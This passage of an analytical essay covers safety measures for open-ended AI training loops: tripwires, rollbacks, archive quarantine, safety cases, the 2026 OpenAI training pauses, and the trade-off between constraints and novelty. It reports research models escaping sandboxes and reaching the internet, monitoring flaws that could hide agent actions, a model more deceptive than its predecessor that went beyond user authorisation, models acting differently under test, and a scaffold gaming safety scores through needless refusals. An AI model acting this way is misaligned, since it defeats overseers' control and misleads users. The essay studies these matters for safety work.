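A learner that improves steadily on each part of an attack can improve suddenly on the whole attack, which can make the threshold ineffective. Suppose an attack has ten parts that must all succeed, and the learner's success rate on each part grows by 2 points per 100 steps. At 80% per part, it completes the whole attack about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10}$), below the 35% threshold. After another 750 steps, it succeeds at each part 95% of the time and completes the attack in 60% of attempts ($0.95^{10}$). The run would stop just as the learner reached the unacceptable score,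 leaving no margin in case weak elicitation had made the measured score too low.

The jump in complete exploits between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, described earlier, followed a similar pattern. But that comparison is between finished models, so it doesn't show how fast the change came during training. Designers could still set the tripwire on skill at the separate parts of an attack, which grows more steadily, and use the complete attack as a second measure.

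A test also stops being useful when the learner gets everything right. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the flaws during training, so it built another version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that evaluation, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

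A perfect score still triggers a tripwire, since it is above any threshold. But it can't show how far above the threshold the learner is or whether it is still improving, and designers need that information to decide how far to roll back. Prior exposure to the items inflates the score, which is safer than lowering it, although a team that has seen one inflated score may be quicker to dismiss the next high score. Replacement tests are also often small. With 20 items, the sampling allowance near 45% grows from 10 points to 22, so the threshold would have to be about 23%.

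No threshold helps with a skill or behaviour that the tests don't cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and restored limited access after training the model further and adding monitoring that follows whole sequences of actions. OpenAI reports that improvement on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use, and says that a test should match the length and variety of the work a model will do. An untested ability could go unnoticed in the same way as these failures of behaviour. Sheth and colleagues want tests for open-ended systems to change along with the system, for instance by getting harder as it improves.

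A very general measure might serve as a backstop. On 1 December 2026, OpenAI proposed basing capability limits on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the $i$th of $N$ words, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right),$$

so a model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on the proposal, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. That is a serious weakness for the loops described here, which train by reinforcement learning. A learner could become much better at solving problems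 with no change in how well it predicts ordinary text.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track this and set blocking thresholds for it.

### Halting, rolling back and quarantining the archive

When a tripwire goes off, the loop first has to stop, and the shutdown itself can be fast. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report from November 2026, says that OpenAI's "Control Room" can cut off the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built it into the systems that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each research job having its own shutdown code. Most of the 250-step delay in the earlier example would therefore come from scoring the test and deciding what to do. Designers can remove the time spent deciding by making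 the halt automatic.

The team then returns the learner to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of its weights. The most recent copy that passed is often a poor choice. It may have scored 34% when the threshold was 35%, in which case it would cross the threshold again almost as soon as training resumed. A better option is to retest several older copies with more items and return to one saved before the score began to climb. If the team has found a better way to elicit the skill, it has to use that method on the older copies too, since some of them may have passed only because the test was weak.

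If the task generator is a separate model, it needs to be rolled back along with the learner. It has adapted to a stronger learner, and perhaps to gaps in the task filter, so restoring only the learner would leave it with a generator already trained to write the later tasks. In Absolute Zero, one network both generates and solves the tasks, so a single rollback is enough.

The archive is a bigger problem because it still holds the tasks that built up the skill. The loop would use them as examples when generating new tasks, so the restored learner could acquire the skill again, possibly faster than before. Designers should therefore keep the suspect tasks out of both training and the generator's prompts.

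They could try to quarantine only the tasks that descend from a known bad one, but ancestry spreads quickly. Suppose 10% of the archive is suspect, and the generator gets six random earlier tasks as examples, as in Absolute Zero. The chance that a new task has at least one suspect parent is

$$1 - 0.9^6 \approx 0.47.$$

If those new tasks count as suspect too, most of the archive soon will. It is then simpler to save a copy of the archive with every checkpoint and restore the two together. Tasks added after the restored checkpoint go into quarantine. Older tasks also need checking, because the climb in the score may have started with them.

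The quarantined tasks are worth keeping for study. In a sealed environment, researchers could train one copy of the restored learner on half of them and a second copy on the other half, then compare the two on the hazardous test. If one copy gains much more, they can split its half again to narrow down which tasks teach the skill. With 400 items per test, a difference of less than about 7 points could be chance. If both copies gain equally, the skill probably comes from transfer across many tasks, and quarantining selected tasks would not keep it out. The designers would then have to end the run earlier or restrict who can use the model.

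OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines contain the closest published parallel. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, they call for developers to be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model's output, such as generating data or grading answers, so that they can remove its effects. An open-ended loop constantly reuses its own output, so developers would need to record each use from the first step.

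### What stopped training runs in 2026

OpenAI paused training more than once in 2026, mostly in response to incidents. None of the runs was described as an open-ended loop.

Immediately after the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and held back its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. The large run restarted on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

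*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked the August pause to the unreleased model's escape from its sandbox. OpenAI gave two reasons, the breach and early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks. Astra had no part in the breach. The second reason comes close to a threshold set in advance, because OpenAI had already defined the Critical level and acted as soon as it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached it. From 7 August, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, not just during training and evaluation. But the level is a description in words, and it required stronger safeguards, so a run that already had them could presumably have continued.

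On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed on 1 October.

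Outsiders have confirmed only part of this work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had themselves found several flaws in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

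OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, after tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, another of Mowshowitz's commentaries, quotes a press report that the company hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. This would resemble a rollback, since the company would discard the later training and return to the earlier model.

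| What stopped | What prompted it | Did a threshold set in advance trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal use of a long-running model, reported in July | Failures during use | No |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning for two weeks, and the largest run until 28 August | The Hugging Face breach and early evidence about Astra | In part, through the Critical level |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | A model reached the internet | No |
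| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | No passing score reported |
| Anthropic: pretraining of new frontier models, for six weeks | Not safety incidents, according to Anthropic | None reported |

A policy of pausing training after incidents works only if the hazard causes an incident. In an open-ended loop with a well-sealed environment, the hazard might not cause one, and training would then continue until somebody measured what the learner could do.

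OpenAI's monitoring system, introduced in August, has all the parts of a tripwire, but it monitors behaviour instead of ability. Classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the 30-minute limit described earlier applies, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue, as a tripwire should. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. The guidelines it published the following month go further. Under them, a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

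### Safety cases for training

Those guidelines appear in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability and make the argument harder to complete.

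Under the guidelines, several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the case, and each could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would be held accountable for the case in their performance reviews. The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model.

With a tripwire, training continues unless a test goes badly, but with a safety case it continues only if somebody can argue that it is safe. A safety case can therefore cover dangers that have no test, provided reviewers are willing to reject an argument with gaps. Mowshowitz worries about relying on listing risks one by one. He also wants an attempted violation to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it, and he doubts that the whole list would be a sufficient case for a very advanced system.

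The phrase "in a given context" is a problem for an open-ended loop because the tasks, the archive and the learner all change during the run. An argument written at step 0 gradually stops describing the system. The case would therefore need an expiry date, which designers could set with the growth calculation above, and a new review on that date.

By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release. Two days earlier, it had signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also by Mowshowitz, quotes the terms, which give each assessor access to checkpoints and training data according to its needs. Apollo will examine, among other claims, the claim that training did not reward models for working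 against their developers. It will publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

### Will a developer keep its promise to stop?

A tripwire works only if the developer actually stops when it is triggered. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. It withdrew that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on, the least careful companies might end up in the lead.

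The argument has some force for a company racing to build the most capable model. It is much weaker for a single experimental loop, where stopping one run and going back to a checkpoint may set the work back by days. Anthropic gave up a commitment that would bind it before it knew the consequences, but it has continued to pause particular work when it saw a reason to, as it did with its higher-risk training environments in the summer.

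Existing binding commitments may not cover a model that is still in training. OpenAI's governance framework for complying with Californian and European law applies its risk process to models deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model evading oversight. A model could therefore acquire a dangerous skill during training without falling under either provision.

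OpenAI's December proposal tries to remove the competitive penalty through shared standards. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models passed each agreed capability limit. For the first limit, the evidence would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. The limits could move as safety techniques improved. The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play. Outsiders also can't check the perplexity figures that OpenAI published with it, because they come from the company's internal code.

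## How much novelty do the constraints cost?

Every method described so far limits what the loop can explore. A filter removes tasks, a closed region rules out part of the search, and a tripwire stops further training. People build open-ended loops to find things nobody planned, so these limits may also prevent some of the discoveries they wanted. Researchers disagree about how large this loss is, and few have measured it.

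### Control against creativity

Ecoffet and colleagues describe a tension between creativity and control, which they attribute to the designer's indirect influence on an open-ended search. The designer sets incentives and starting conditions but doesn't choose what the search produces, much as a regulator sets the rules of an economy without deciding what companies will invent.

Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the tension between constraints and novelty with two societies that want the same new technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share every finding. In the other, a central agency assigns their work and restricts what they tell one another. The open society might also discover and publish a better biological weapon, while the controlled one might make very little progress. They don't claim to know which arrangement between these extremes is best.

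Their examples from biology are mixed. Breeders turned wolves into dogs and produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, so people can sometimes reshape the products of an open-ended process afterwards. But the cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without affecting the problem they were meant to solve. The fox example is only partly encouraging for safety, because breeders can see whether a fox is tame, while a learner's hazardous skill may stay hidden until somebody tests for it.

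### The stepping-stone objection

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who study evolutionary computation, argue in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* that nobody can recognise the most valuable stepping stones in advance, because they rarely resemble what they lead to. POET's stumpy obstacle course, which improved walking on flat ground, fits this description. If Stanley and Lehman are right, any filter will discard some stepping stones without its designers knowing which ones.

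How much this matters depends on how many routes lead to the same ability. Suppose an ability requires a chain of 20 tasks, and a filter rejects 2% of harmless tasks at random. The whole chain gets through with probability

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67.$$

If five separate chains lead to the ability, and each has a 67% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is $1-(1-0.67)^5$, or over 99%. But a safety judge's false alarms will be concentrated in certain subjects. If it rejects half of the harmless tasks in computer security, and all five chains consist of such tasks, the chance falls to about 1 in 200,000. These numbers are invented, and a real loop could often replace a rejected task with a similar one. Still, the example suggests that a filter will reduce novelty only a little in most subjects, but a lot in those closest to the forbidden skill.

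The objection is also awkward for anyone who wants no filter at all, because if nobody can tell which tasks lead to something valuable, nobody can tell which lead to something dangerous either.

### Can a loop have speed, novelty and safety?

Sheth and colleagues make the broader claim that open-ended AI faces a trilemma between speed, novelty and safety. Speed is how fast the system produces artifacts, novelty is how original they are, and safety means keeping to constraints and avoiding harm. They write that improving any two of these "necessarily degrades the third".

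They call the trade-off structural but don't derive it from their definitions. Their evidence is one case, the OpenClaw agent software, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch. Its community registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. There is no comparison with a registry that grew more slowly or had less novel skills, so we can't tell whether speed and novelty caused the vulnerabilities or whether the cause was simply poor security practices.

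Sheth and colleagues also state a weaker and more plausible version, that a system can't maximise all three at once. The Pareto front is the set of designs that can't be improved in one quality without getting worse in another. A loop on the front can become safer only by losing speed or novelty, but a loop that isn't on it can improve all three, and there is no reason to think that today's experimental loops have reached the front.

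A different trilemma comes with a mathematical argument. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, claim that a society of AI agents can't combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation from human input and lasting safety. Let $\pi^*$ be the human safety standard and $\Theta_t$ the state of the system after round $t$. In an isolated system, each state depends only on the one before, so

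$$I(\pi^*;\Theta_{t+1}) \leq I(\pi^*;\Theta_t),$$

where $I$ measures how much information the state contains about the standard. The system can't gain such information, but the inequality allows it to keep what it has. This step alone therefore doesn't prove that safety must decline. Wang and colleagues add that agents trained only on their own output get no reminder of safe behaviour that this output happens to omit, which is a plausible cause of decline but also depends on isolation. Human audits and outside tests would break that isolation. Neither speed nor novelty appears in the inequality, so it doesn't support the claim by Sheth and colleagues.

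Two recent surveys are more cautious. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) leaves open whether a loop can stay safe without human input. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) explains how selecting for usefulness could make safety drift, but explicitly doesn't claim that usefulness and safety always conflict.

### Constraints that also help the loop

Broken tasks are a clear counterexample to the strong version of the trilemma. For example, discarding OMNI-EPIC's faulty cube task would make learning faster and safer without losing anything the loop's designers wanted.

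A filter can even protect novelty. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-play loop for tasks with no single correct answer, such as writing a plan or a summary. The generator bases each task on a Wikipedia article, and the learner has to search for the information it needs. A frozen copy of the starting model rejects tasks that are unrelated to the article or refer to things the learner couldn't identify. Without these checks, the generator got its reward by writing generic tasks unrelated to the article.

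The loop also drops tasks on which the learner's average score is below 0.2 or above 0.8. Even with all this filtering, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gained an average of 5.4 to 10.4 points across eight tests. Each either beat a copy trained on roughly 9,000 curated prompts or trailed it by at most about 1.6 points. But none of the checks tests for harm, so a safety filter might not have the same benefit.

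Hughes and colleagues take a similar view of safety in general. They describe many safety problems as practical limitations of current open-ended systems, and want researchers to solve them while improving capability because the solutions may depend on how a system works. For example, if people can no longer understand what a system produces, they can't oversee it. The system also stops being open-ended by Hughes and colleagues' definition, because its output is no longer learnable to a human observer. Without guidance, a system could produce obscure theorems or useless proteins, so being able to steer it would make it more useful as well as safer.

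This argument is convincing about the need to understand and steer the system, but it doesn't cover every hazard. Designers who wanted only a productive system would have no reason to stop it from producing ever better cyberattacks. Hughes and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to direct an open-ended system towards a goal while keeping it open-ended.

One way to work on both together is to select for safety within the loop. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) suggests adding safety tests to the benchmark that each version must pass before it can produce the next. The paper's initial benchmarks measured only capabilities, so this remains a proposal.

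### What researchers have measured

The clearest figures on how much is lost by requiring safety come from *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025), which searches over scaffolds, the code that organises calls to a language model into a team of agents. The search started with seven hand-designed scaffolds, and a language model produced ten new ones in each of 20 generations. It grouped similar scaffolds together and bred from the Pareto front of capability and safety in each group.

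They ran it separately for three capability tests: DROP (reading comprehension), MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (difficult science questions). Each cell in the table gives the capability score followed by the safety score.

| Capability test | Most capable hand-designed scaffold | Most capable evolved scaffold | Safest evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 78.0 / 25.8 | 79.0 / 46.4 | 62.0 / 86.0 |
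| MMLU | 81.6 / 25.8 | 85.2 / 54.0 | 84.0 / 84.4 |
| GPQA | 32.4 / 22.8 | 39.2 / 52.0 | 31.2 / 95.2 |

The most capable evolved scaffolds were much safer than the hand-designed ones and at least as capable, so the first gains in safety came with no loss of capability. The safest evolved scaffold scored lower than the most capable one, by 17 points on DROP and 1.2 points on MMLU. The MMLU difference is well within the margin of error.

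The GPQA scaffold with a safety score of 95.2 inflated that score by refusing questions outside its subject. It scored only 49.6 on a test of helpfulness, while every hand-designed scaffold scored above 85. Designers who measure a constraint's drawbacks therefore need a test that penalises needless refusals.

*Harmony Harness* (2026) reports a similar result for the software that surrounds a single agent. In a small search of 15 new candidates, the best one scored 13.3 points higher on functionality and 20.0 points higher on security than the starting version. These scores come from the tasks that guided the search, so they are probably too high. A search for safety alone produced an agent that was secure on tasks but failed to complete them.

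Neither search changes a model's weights. When training does, the loss of ability can depend on where the safety examples come from. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model lost 22.6 points in reasoning after safety training on data from a different family of models. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) found that leaving self-generated examples out of the teacher model's training barely affected safety scores, but lowered the score on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, from 72.7% to 64.6%. Using a learner's own safe answers to repair its refusals during a run may therefore preserve more of its ability.

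Researchers have measured the losses from some constraints inside open-ended loops, but these constraints weren't designed to block hazardous skills. When Kwan and colleagues froze the generator, the learner stopped improving after the first of three rounds. Freezing did much less harm in *Skill Self-Play*, where it lowered performance by 2 points. In the apartment-layout experiment described earlier, steering the search reduced how much of the map it covered.

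No published experiment appears to compare the coverage, learning speed or final ability of the same open-ended loop with and without a filter for hazardous skills. The selective discovery benchmark would measure part of this difference.

A direct experiment would compare three versions of a loop: one with no safety filter, one with the filter, and one that rejects the same number of tasks at random. The random version would show whether any loss of novelty comes from having fewer tasks or from losing particular stepping stones. Since chance events can send a search in a new direction, researchers would also have to repeat each version. They could use a method that Ecoffet and colleagues suggest, which is to run a search for a while, copy it, and continue the copies with different random seeds. The novelty lost to the filter would be the difference that remains after accounting for variation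 between copies.

### Objections to constraining open-ended systems

Sheth and colleagues answer three objections to their call for safety work, one of which is that open-ended systems with many agents may develop cooperative behaviour and regulate themselves. They reply that agents that coordinate in a controlled setting may not do so over long, weakly constrained runs, and that groups can also amplify failures. This reply is sound. In the agent community Moltbook, Wang and colleagues observed agents reinforcing one another's false beliefs, although that evidence is qualitative. The decline in Absolute Zero's refusals also gives no sign of self-regulation.

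Another objection is that open-ended search improves safety by finding weaknesses in other models. Sheth and colleagues agree, but say the risks still need study. They are right, but their reply leaves out a drawback of filtering. A filter that rejected every attack task would also prevent loops like Self-RedTeam, which made models safer by having them practise attacks. Designers could allow such tasks in a separate, closely guarded loop and keep its attacker away from users.

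Sceptics argue that constraints on open-ended systems may be unenforceable, or so restrictive that they destroy the benefits. Sheth and colleagues reply that they want early safety analysis, not broad constraints on development. This is their weakest reply, because it doesn't show that any constraint would work. It also fits poorly with their trilemma, under which more safety requires giving up some speed or novelty. *What If AI Never Stops Learning?*, a summary by the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, where one of the researchers works, acknowledges that tight constraints may limit the creativity that makes these systems valuable.

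The sceptics are partly right about task filters, since a learner can gain a hazardous skill from harmless tasks. Their objection is much weaker against constraints that don't require predicting what a task will teach. For example, a developer can stop a run or refuse to release a model without knowing which tasks made it dangerous.

### Restricting tasks or restricting access

Designers can also leave the choice of tasks unrestricted and instead limit what the learner can access during training and who can use it afterwards. Sheth and colleagues suggest using sandboxes and limiting real-world actions to reduce risk while better oversight develops.

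*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a loop that works largely this way. An agent rewrites the software that runs it and could delete any safety rules written there, so the researchers put their safeguards where the agent can't edit them. These include isolated sandboxes, limited network access and a scan for reward hacking, and none of them restricts the subjects the agent works on.

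| | Restricting tasks | Restricting access and use |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the search | Removes tasks and whatever they would have led to | Removes only tasks that need the blocked access |
| Hazardous skill in the learner | May be weaker | Can develop fully |
| If someone steals or publishes the weights | Any reduction in skill remains, though further training may undo it | The protection is gone |
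| If the restriction proves unnecessary | The loop has to train again | The developer can lift it at once |

Restricting access should usually preserve more novelty, though nobody seems to have compared the two approaches in the same loop. It still rules out tasks that need a live network. Designers can make up for part of that loss, as Kwan and colleagues did by having their learner search a fixed collection of documents.

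The better choice depends largely on what will happen to the weights. A company that keeps them on its own servers and vets its users can let the loop explore more widely, as long as it can protect the weights from theft. A team that plans to publish its model can't control access afterwards, so before release it has to limit what the model can do, even if that means losing some useful abilities.
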